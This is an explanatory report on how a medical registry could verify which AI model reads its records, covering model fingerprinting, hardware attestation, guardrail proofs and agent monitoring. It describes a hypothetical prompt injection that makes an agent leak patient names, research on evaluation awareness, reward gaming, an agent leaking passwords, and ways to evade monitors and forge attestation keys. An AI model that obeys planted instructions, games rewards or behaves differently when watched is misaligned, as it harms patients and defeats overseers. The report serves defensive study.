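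Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask a model about facts so obscure that they are at the limit of what it knows. For example, a model may repeatedly give the same wrong length for a little-known tunnel, while other models give different lengths. In their tests of four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. The auditor can keep generating new questions, so the company can't recognise them from a fixed list.

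Across 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 full substitutions that a host might plausibly make to save money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. It also made no errors on five models when the researchers varied the system prompt, the randomness setting and the documents supplied with each question. IRIS raised four false alarms in Fang and colleagues' 16 honest controls. A KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

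Partial swaps are harder for KBF to detect. Two rounds of questions reached 95% detection only when the host swapped at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Fang and colleagues offer no guarantee of security against a host that recognises every probe.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a test that works with ordinary requests and is better at detecting when a host swaps in another model for a small share of them. Honest hosts run the same model with different settings. For example, they may choose a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, or discourage repetition. Such choices shift all the answers together, whereas a partial swap makes a few stand out.

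The auditor runs the claimed model over each returned answer and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance the surprise would have if the claimed model had chosen the token. Suppose a three-token answer has surprises of 0.2, 0.1 and 6.9, the last for a token with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the averages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and the variances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, then z is 6.2 / √1.5, or about 5.1.

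The test then finds the single temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero overall, and counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the host if that count is higher than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It falsely flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. After Mei and colleagues adjusted model equality testing to tolerate the same differences between honest services, it had no power to detect substitution from short answers. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

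All three exceptions involved the previous release of the claimed model, which matters to the registry because a swap between versions 3 and 4 would be similar. When one host served that release, the test detected it 33% of the time on short answers and 69% of the time on long ones. When the developer's own platform served it, the test almost never detected it on long answers, even with 25% of requests swapped.

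### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning alongside its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a watermark in that summary. Their method, SUMMARK, needs the host to take part:

1. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models.
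2. The auditor trains a small adapter that makes the model use its chosen tokens more often in summaries. The host switches the adapter on only when writing the summary, so the answer itself is largely unaffected.
3. The auditor later counts those tokens in a published summary and compares the total with the usual range for the claimed model.

For example, genuine summaries of 200 tokens might contain 120 of the chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A summary with 75 would be 4.5 standard deviations below the mean.

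The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, swapping the model for half of the requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of the swaps, depending on the subject, and 87% for the hardest pair of models. Deleting words or shuffling sentences barely affected detection. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. When the researchers trained a substitute model to copy watermarked summaries, up to 63% of its forgeries passed.

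The bigger weakness for the registry is that SUMMARK doesn't check the answer. The company could have version 4 read the report and stage the tumour, then have version 3 write the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that proving where the answer came from would require tying the answer to the summary or attesting the server.

### What a data holder can do with the evidence

If an outside agent fetches records from the registry's server, the server receives only the agent's requests, so the registry has no answers to examine. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a study that distinguished 14 models by the actions and timings a website recorded as their agents browsed it. The same method could help the registry investigate an unknown visitor that explores its server freely. An agent that downloads reports in a fixed order would reveal much less about its model, because ordinary code determines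 most of what it does.

A failed test is a good reason to investigate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried LLMmap, an older fingerprint test that sends eight fixed questions, on services whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. If 100 of 1,000 hosts were substituting models, a test with those error rates would flag 95 of them along with 27 honest hosts. More than a fifth of the flagged hosts would be honest, so the registry should repeat the test and ask for the company's logs before it cancels a contract. Fang and colleagues likewise describe KBF as statistical screening. It flagged 7 of 28 services in one field study, but they say other evidence is needed to find the causes.

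A service can pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official one. All three reseller versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in the LLMmap test, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions where Google's own service scored 84%. Nobody outside those companies knows why. A registry that relied on the fingerprint would have accepted all three.

These tests suit uses where the customer can repair a mistake. In research on public data, for example, a researcher who discovers that the model was swapped can rerun the work. The tests are a poor basis for giving a system access to patient records. The company could pass an audit on Monday with version 3 and load version 4 on Tuesday, and the registry can't undo the disclosure when the next audit fails. Before releasing a record, the registry needs evidence about the machine that will read it. Even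 with that evidence, an occasional fingerprint test would be worth the small effort, since it could reveal that somebody had entered the wrong model's hash in the approved list.

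## Does knowing the software tell you how it will behave?

A matching hash shows that version 3 is running, but what version 3 does also depends on the text it reads and on chance. With ordinary software, someone who has read the code can usually predict what it will do with a given file. Nobody can predict a model's behavior by reading several hundred gigabytes of weights. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee its behavior.

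The chance that an agent takes action a can be written as

P(a | w, s, x)

where w is the weights, s is the agent's setup (its standing instructions, tools and serving code), and x is everything it reads during the task. Attestation can fix w and s. The registry doesn't know x until each report arrives, and even with all three fixed, the formula gives only a probability.

A model's setup can greatly affect how it behaves. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, that model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% with the one used on claude.ai. When Anthropic's safeguards block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes answers instead. A data holder that wanted to identify "Fable 5.1" as customers use it would therefore need the hashes of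 both models.

### A hijacked agent with a valid permission

Suppose version 3 is working through a batch of 50 lung cancer reports, using a small outside service to look up which edition of the staging rules applies. One report came from a clinic whose software lets outside offices add comments, and an attacker has added a prompt injection. It instructs any AI reading the report to include each patient's name and diagnosis in these lookups. Version 3 does so for the rest of the batch, and the attacker collects the names from the service's logs.

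Every condition in the registry's policy still holds, because nobody has changed a file and version 3 reads only the 50 reports it may read. It also stages all of them correctly, so the epidemiologist has no reason to look further.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues tested this kind of concealed attack in a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants planted text in emails, files and web pages that agents would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. About 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

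The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker can keep trying, and in the competition the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, withstood the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers will also look for attacks the scenarios left out, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt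 injection may never be fully solved.

An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables set on the computer instead and leaked live passwords.

### Asking somebody to vouch for a property

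The registry cares about the hash only because of what its own tests showed about version 3. Property attestation makes this link between a hash and a property of the software explicit. *PAL\*M* explains that the verifier still receives a signed measurement, but a trusted authority supplies the reference values for software that has a certain property. In ordinary attestation, the registry could compute the reference value itself.

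For example, an association of cancer registries might test many models and publish the hashes of those that kept patients' names out of their answers. The registry could then accept any model on the list, including version 4, without repeating the tests. The chip would still sign only a hash, so the registry would be relying on the association for the claim about names.

*Laminator* (2024) runs training or testing inside an Intel enclave, measures the inputs and outputs, and uses those measurements to make model cards and similar documents verifiable. A verifier has to trust two separate sets of keys, the chip maker's and those of certifiers who vouch for properties. Some of those properties, such as where the training data came from, can't be computed from the files.

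Earlier work focused on training data. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a verifier that trains many "shadow models" on datasets with known mixtures and learns to recognise each mixture from a model's weights. It also covers a cryptographic method and a hybrid of the two. The registry could use such methods to check whether a model was trained on patients like its own, but it would still need to test how well the model stages them.

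Allen, Anchuri and colleagues discuss the harder case of secret code in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). A developer can prove that a particular secret program is running, but this doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy. They describe using a language model inside a TEE to read the code, look for known weaknesses and backdoors, and issue a score tied to the code's hash, while keeping the code private. They say it is an open research question whether such an audit can withstand code written to pass it.

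*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists an agent's model version, permissions, guardrails and "capability bounds" as things an attestation can cover. A machine can measure the first three because they are facts about files and settings, but a capability bound is a prediction, and a signature on it shows only who made the prediction.

### Running the safety test inside a TEE

An authority's claim is more useful if others can verify that the test took place. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a way to do this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). It has three steps, the first of them optional:

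1. **Preparation.** The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, which rounds the weights to make the model smaller. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to a fresh TEE, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and test.
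3. **Use.** Another TEE retrieves that statement and loads the model, but stops if the hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, it signs a statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

The auditor never sees the weights. The developer can't train the model on the test questions because it never sees them. The registry could build a secret test from reports its own staff have already staged. If the company loaded version 4 by mistake, the third step would fail before that version received any patient's report.

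The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The researchers put 500 prompts from each benchmark to it and to the same model elsewhere:

| | Rounded model in the enclave | Rounded model on an ordinary CPU | Unrounded model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
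| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because Amazon's enclaves had to run the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, and the recent measurements on Blackwell GPUs suggest it could now be much lower.

The 7.5-percentage-point difference in MMLU scores between the rounded and full models is a bigger concern. The protocol lets a developer audit the rounded model and serve the full one, on the argument that the first approximates the second. The registry should accept an audit only of the exact model files that will be used to read its records.

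A verified result also has the usual statistical uncertainty. The enclave model gave 12 toxic answers to 500 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 4.1% on prompts of the same kind. The signature is a reason to trust the count of 12, but it doesn't narrow that range.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a separate program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. Many services advertise one, but a customer can't see whether it runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for each answer that the guardrail ran.

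The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings, when it starts. The developer then loads the agent, which the TEE doesn't measure, so its instructions can stay secret. After each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with

d = Hash(x, r)

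where x is the user's request and r is the answer. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the request and answer, and compares both with the signed values.

The researchers tried three kinds of tampering with their prototype, which ran OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. The TEE slowed each step by 25% to 38%:

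| Step | With the proof | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking content with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Checking facts with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Signing took another tenth of a second, and the user's check took about 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave keeps its whole operating environment in memory.

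The guardrail itself made many mistakes. When Llama Guard 3 flagged something as unsafe, it was right 59% of the time (its precision), and it found 54% of the unsafe content (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / 1.13 ≈ 0.56

If a batch contained 100 unsafe items, Llama Guard would catch 54, miss 46 and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones. For each of the 46 it missed, the user would still receive a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Loki did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false statements.

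Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. Besides ordinary errors, they worry that a dishonest developer could download the open-source guardrail and practise against it until harmful answers get through. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a genuine proof. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers add only text prompts, not code.

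The prototype also called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard on outside servers, so the proof doesn't cover the weights of either model.

The registry's attacker wouldn't need to defeat Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content. A patient's name in a lookup isn't toxic, so the guardrail would probably let it through.

### Attesting what the agent does

In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), Li, Niu and colleagues address hijacked agents on supercomputers, where users share files and machines and an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. Their system, AEGIS, compares the agent's actions with what its job should require.

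In AEGIS, each job has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use. The profile also limits the job's running time, its data volumes, and the data that may pass between projects or agents. A user can write the profile, adapt a template, or have a language model infer one from the task. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute a less restrictive one.

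A monitor in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, connects to a network address or starts a program. Every second, it sends signed evidence to a central verifier. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The researchers staged four attacks: poisoned data in shared files, text left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second, and the verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. In a separate simulation, three conventional defences detected two of the four attacks and a fourth defence detected none.

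AEGIS needed several kinds of check to do this. In the simulation, removing any one of four mechanisms let one attack through, and a policy based only on file paths caught no attacks. One of the four, a list of known injection patterns, is off by default.

Li and colleagues also ran six harmless workflows with 42 actions and saw no false alarms. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

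Typically, no more than 519 bytes escaped before detection, but only because the test attacks tried to send so little. A connection carrying 100 megabits per second can send about 6 megabytes in half a second, or more than a thousand pathology reports of 5 kilobytes each. AEGIS limits the damage after an attack begins but doesn't stop the first violation.

The quality of the profile also limits AEGIS's guarantee. The hijacked version 3 uses a permitted tool to send slightly longer messages than usual to a permitted service. AEGIS would probably not flag this unless the registry had set a very tight limit on volume.

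Finally, AEGIS relies on the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler being trustworthy. A supercomputing centre controls all three, but the registry's contractor runs its own machines. The registry would therefore need the monitor to run inside the confidential virtual machine, so that the hardware quote covered the monitor and the kernel beneath it.

The scheme proposed in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) similarly depends on its rules. It would issue a certificate only if a contract authorized every recorded step, the record is tamper-evident, and others can replay it. If the contract allowed free-text lookups, the hijacked batch would qualify for a certificate.

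### How well a passed test predicts the next case

The best public evidence on this question comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to predict how often it would occur after release. They later compared these predictions with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases.

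When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate as using the simulation. For "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

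The registry can run such a test better than OpenAI can, because next year's pathology reports will look much like last year's. It could give version 3 several thousand old reports and get a good estimate of its accuracy on ordinary ones. But the registry would learn little about attacks this way, because old reports contain few or none.

A collection of attacks can also look more thorough than it is. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack.

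Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that 24 could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. Changing how a harmful request was framed raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. They conclude that test results can overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use.

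Developers look for signs that a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being in one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the rate on most safety tests matched the rate in real use, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Running the test in a TEE doesn't solve this problem, because a model that behaves well only during tests has the same hash afterwards.

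### Narrow tools and narrow permissions

Limiting what an agent can do is often more effective than predicting what it will do. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The hash of the model's weights would be the same in both settings, although the settings differ in more than the tools available.

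Narrow access can be hard to set up with common software. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent that logs in to a server using the Model Context Protocol typically gains access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each. This also exposes tools the agent should never use, both to the agent and to any injected text it reads. The registry could avoid this by putting its one record-reading tool on a separate server.

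*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a mediator that authorizes each action and refuses any type it doesn't recognise. In its example, a model writes an email whose recipient, subject and text did not exist a moment earlier, so nobody could have listed that exact action in advance. A policy can still limit the form an action takes. Three such limits would help against the registry's attacker:

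- The measured program, not the model, sends each lookup, and the lookup contains only a date. Version 3 then has nowhere to put a name.
- The program accepts only one of 16 stage codes as an answer. A hijacked model can still give a wrong stage, but each answer can carry at most 4 bits of hidden information.
- The program clears the model's context after every report, so an injection in one report can't affect the other 49.

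The second limit makes it harder to detect a swapped model from its answers. A paragraph of explanation with each stage would help, but it would also give a hijacked model room to leak a patient's history.

Permissions can also shrink during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests responding to signs of trouble by requiring human approval, refreshing the agent's context or ending only the affected task. If version 3 started requesting reports out of order, the registry could pause that batch and let the others continue.

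### Which claims attestation can support

The registry's three limits are all ordinary code. A reviewer can read the few lines that reject anything except a stage code and work out how they handle every possible answer, including one from a hijacked model. Attestation then shows that those lines are running. No comparable review exists for the model's weights, so claims about how the model will behave remain estimates from tests.

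| Claim | Can attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| The model now running is the one that scored 96% on the registry's test | Yes, if the evidence covers the weights and the test |
| Only a valid stage code can leave the program | Yes, for every input, if the reviewed code is correct |
| The agent opened no files outside its batch this morning | Yes, for that period, if the quote also covers the monitor |
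| Version 3 will stage next year's reports equally well | Only by showing that the tested model is still in use |
| Version 3 will ignore instructions hidden in a report | No |

The registry should therefore set permissions on the assumption that version 3 will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. If the measured program limits version 3 to one report at a time and one stage code per answer, a successful injection results in a wrong stage, which the registry's staff can correct. If the program allows free-text lookups and a context shared across reports, the same injection could expose the whole batch.

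## Can the proof be forged?

The registry releases its records to whatever software a valid quote identifies, so a company that can forge a quote can read the records with any software. A quote is reliable only if six assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What the company could do if it is false | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make two files with the same hash | Get one file approved and run the other | Holds for the hashes in use |
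| Nobody can sign without the private key | Write a quote in the name of any chip | Holds against ordinary computers |
| Every challenge is new | Replay a quote from before it changed the software | Holds in sound designs, but some products got it wrong |
| The connection ends in the attested software | Show one machine's quote and send the records to another | Researchers found flaws in several products |
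| The chip keeps its key secret | Sign any measurements, with no protection running | Researchers have extracted keys from Intel and AMD chips |
| The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips | Pass off an ordinary program as a protected chip | No publicly known failure |

### Hashes and signature schemes

Finding a file that matches an approved SHA-384 measurement would take about 2³⁸⁴ guesses. Varying two files until their hashes match each other is easier, and takes about 2¹⁹². This attack matters if the company builds the image itself, because it could submit a harmless file for approval and then use the matching one. Tinfoil's hash of the model weights is shorter, at 256 bits, so the same attack would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A trillion computers, each trying a trillion files a second, would need about 11 million years to make that many.

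For signatures, AMD's reports use ECDSA, a standard scheme based on elliptic curves, with a 384-bit curve, as Asad and colleagues explain. NVIDIA's GPU reports use a curve of the same size, and Intel's TDX quotes use a 256-bit one. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point

Q = dG

where G is a fixed point on the curve. Computing Q from d is quick. The best known way for an ordinary computer to work back from Q to d takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on the 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² on the 384-bit one. AMD's root key, at the top of its certificate chain, is a 4,096-bit RSA key instead. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a large number into its two prime factors.

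The strength of an RSA key depends on its length. NIST stopped allowing 1,024-bit keys for new digital signatures after 2013. Compared with a 1,024-bit key, a 2,048-bit key is about a billion times harder to break, and AMD's 4,096-bit root key is about 10²¹ times harder. These figures come from the usual rough estimate for the number field sieve, the best known way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

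Quotes are signed with ECDSA, which factoring doesn't help break, so even a working attack on 1,024-bit RSA would leave the signing keys safe. The registry should still check that no other certificate it relies on, such as the one used to check its verifier's tokens, has a 1,024-bit RSA key.

These estimates assume that nobody finds a much better method. A verifier could change its own signature scheme with a software update, but a chip maker can't change a key check built into a processor's read-only memory. A break in that check's signature scheme could mean replacing the processors.

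A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA, and longer keys would not help much. No publicly known machine can do this yet. Hashes would hold up much better, because the best known quantum search only halves the exponent, from 2³⁸⁴ guesses to about 2¹⁹². Someone who forged a quote in 2040 could not use it to obtain records in 2026, but an eavesdropper could record the registry's encrypted traffic today and decrypt it in 2040, when many of the patients will still be alive. The connection therefore needs a quantum-resistant key exchange before the quote needs a new signature scheme. The engineers who design attested connections are still debating whether to combine old and new schemes or use only the new ones.

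### A genuine quote on the wrong connection

Even with sound cryptography, the registry might send the records to the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) formally analyses protocols for attested TLS, which combine an encrypted connection with attestation. In two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, the server presents its attestation evidence instead of the usual certificate naming its owner, so the client learns what software the server runs but not who owns the server.

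An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Suppose the registry tries to reach its contractor but instead reaches a copy of the approved software in the attacker's garage. If the copy's TEE works, it still protects the records. But if the attacker has stolen the attestation key of any one machine, they can run a fake copy that passes every check. The registry can prevent this by requiring both a quote and an ordinary certificate in the contractor's name.

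This may have seemed unlikely when Sardar and colleagues began their work, because it requires a stolen key. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft on the weaknesses of attestation, notes that hardware attacks have since made it practical.

A subtler problem is the moment at which the chip signs. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compares designs that sign at different points:

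| When the chip signs | Known attacks |
|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Replaying old evidence, or diverting the connection to another server |
| During the handshake | Diverting the connection, or relaying evidence from another machine |
| After the handshake | None |

In a relay attack, the attacker passes the registry's challenge to the genuine agent and gives the agent's quote to the registry as their own. This is enough if the quote covers only a number that the client chose. If the quote also covers the server's public key, as in the method the registry would use, the attacker also needs a copy of the matching private key.

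Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to model seven ways of tying a quote to the handshake, and all seven failed. The keys that encrypt the records depend on the whole handshake, so a quote signed halfway through can't cover them.

A quote signed after the two sides have agreed on a shared secret can be tied to their connection. Both sides compute a short value from the secret, and the server, here the agent, includes it in the quote. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the registry and the agent, which produce different values, say 58 and 91. The agent's quote contains 91, but the registry computed 58, so it rejects the quote. Sardar says this approach has no known attacks, but he is one of its designers, and its formal analysis was still under way in April.

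The flaw reached real products. Meta's private AI service had it even though Trail of Bits had reviewed the system extensively, without formal methods. Meta's version also didn't guarantee that the evidence was fresh. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, September 2026) lists 14 published security notices about attestation during the handshake, with severity scores from 6.3 to at least 9 out of 10. Some of the notices describe the same flaw, because American and European databases each gave it a number. One vendor, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake, and the draft standard's editors withdrew the draft in July. According to the paper, Meta's service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were still vulnerable.

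How serious this is depends on how an attacker might get the private key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that a well-designed protocol fails only if the key leaks, and that a sound TEE leaks it only under physical attack. Sakurai leaves out bugs in the approved software, reasoning that no TEE can prevent them. Sardar and colleagues think leaks are more likely. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly randomised numbers while signalling success, and software that made its TLS key from such numbers might produce one an attacker could guess. The quote would still be valid, because the chip signs the 64 bytes of user data without checking how the software made the key. Signing after the handshake adds little work for the registry, so the registry has no good reason to rely on the key never leaking.

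A company with many existing services may not want to rewrite them all. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds attestation without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. TLSLatch attests that the server's contribution to the current connection's shared secret came from protected memory, while the ordinary certificate still identifies the service.

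### Why encrypted memory can leak keys

Intel and AMD encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory, so somebody who taps the wires between the processor and the memory modules sees only ciphertext. In server chips, however, the encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores a patient's stage at one address, first II, then III, then II. An observer sees ciphertexts such as 7F, 2C and 7F. They can't read the stage, but they can tell that the third value equals the first. If they also know which value each ciphertext stands for, they can read the stage.

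The same weakness lets an attacker put old ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it correctly because the formula does not depend on when the processor wrote it.

Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this by changing an input to the encryption at every write. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel gave up this protection to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A simple scheme with an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would need an extra 128 gigabytes per terabyte, and the processor would have to check and update the counters constantly.

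Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 exploited the weakness this trade-off created. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap is a passive attack that reads data without changing it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it against Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the second-hand parts cost under $1,000. The team obtained an attestation key, and told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with such a key can pass as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

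Battering RAM interferes with the memory instead. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, which built the interposer with the University of Birmingham, says that it cost less than 50 euros and that an attack leaves no trace. De Meulemeester (2026), the lead researcher, reports that the team extracted the SGX key that attestation depends on. On fully updated AMD machines, they forged attestation reports and planted lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines.

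Both attacks worked only with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed that October, works with the newer DDR5, which TDX servers use. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000, but this team spent less than $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which the machine's owner already has.

TEE.fail is the most damaging of the three for the registry. One Intel enclave signs TDX quotes and another certifies the signing key, and both run inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certifying key from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the extraction took about 15 minutes. With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any TDX quote on any computer, with no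 TEE running. They produced a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The attack also undermines GPU attestation, because the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU. With forged TDX quotes, Chuang and colleagues could present the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, then run the work unprotected. The company could do the same with version 4, and the registry would receive valid evidence for both the CPU and the GPU.

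On AMD's newest chips, the team extracted a signing key from ordinary encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine, rather than AMD's attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone tapping the wires. If the stolen key secures a TLS connection, the attacker can carry out a relay attack.

### An attack that needs no screwdriver

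In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe how they extracted the deepest secret in AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software and no physical access. They ended the embargo on this research in May 2026.

AMD makes each signing key depend on the firmware version, so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware can't claim to be up to date. The processor starts from a root seed in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form,

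seed for version v = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

The seed for version 21 is the root hashed 234 times, and the seed for version 20 is the root hashed 235 times. Anyone with the version 21 seed can hash it once more to get version 20's. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks into version 20 can't sign as version 21. But an attacker who has the root seed can sign as any version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

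Shen and Qin chained two attacks to get the seed. MilanLaunchy let them run their own code on AMD's secure processor, the small chip-within-a-chip that signs reports. The attack used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 and repaired in later firmware, but the read-only code that loads the firmware still accepts the old version. BadFuse then exploited missing write protection on the fuses to recover the seed.

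The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. A server's operator can often do this remotely, so a rogue administrator would not have to enter the building.

AMD replied in April that it saw no need to act on BadFuse, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which depends on a flaw already disclosed. That would be a reasonable answer if customers could tell which machines still ran the old firmware. The versioned keys are meant to make this possible, but an attacker with the root seed can forge a report for the newest firmware.

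This table compares the four attacks:

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What the attacker gains | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
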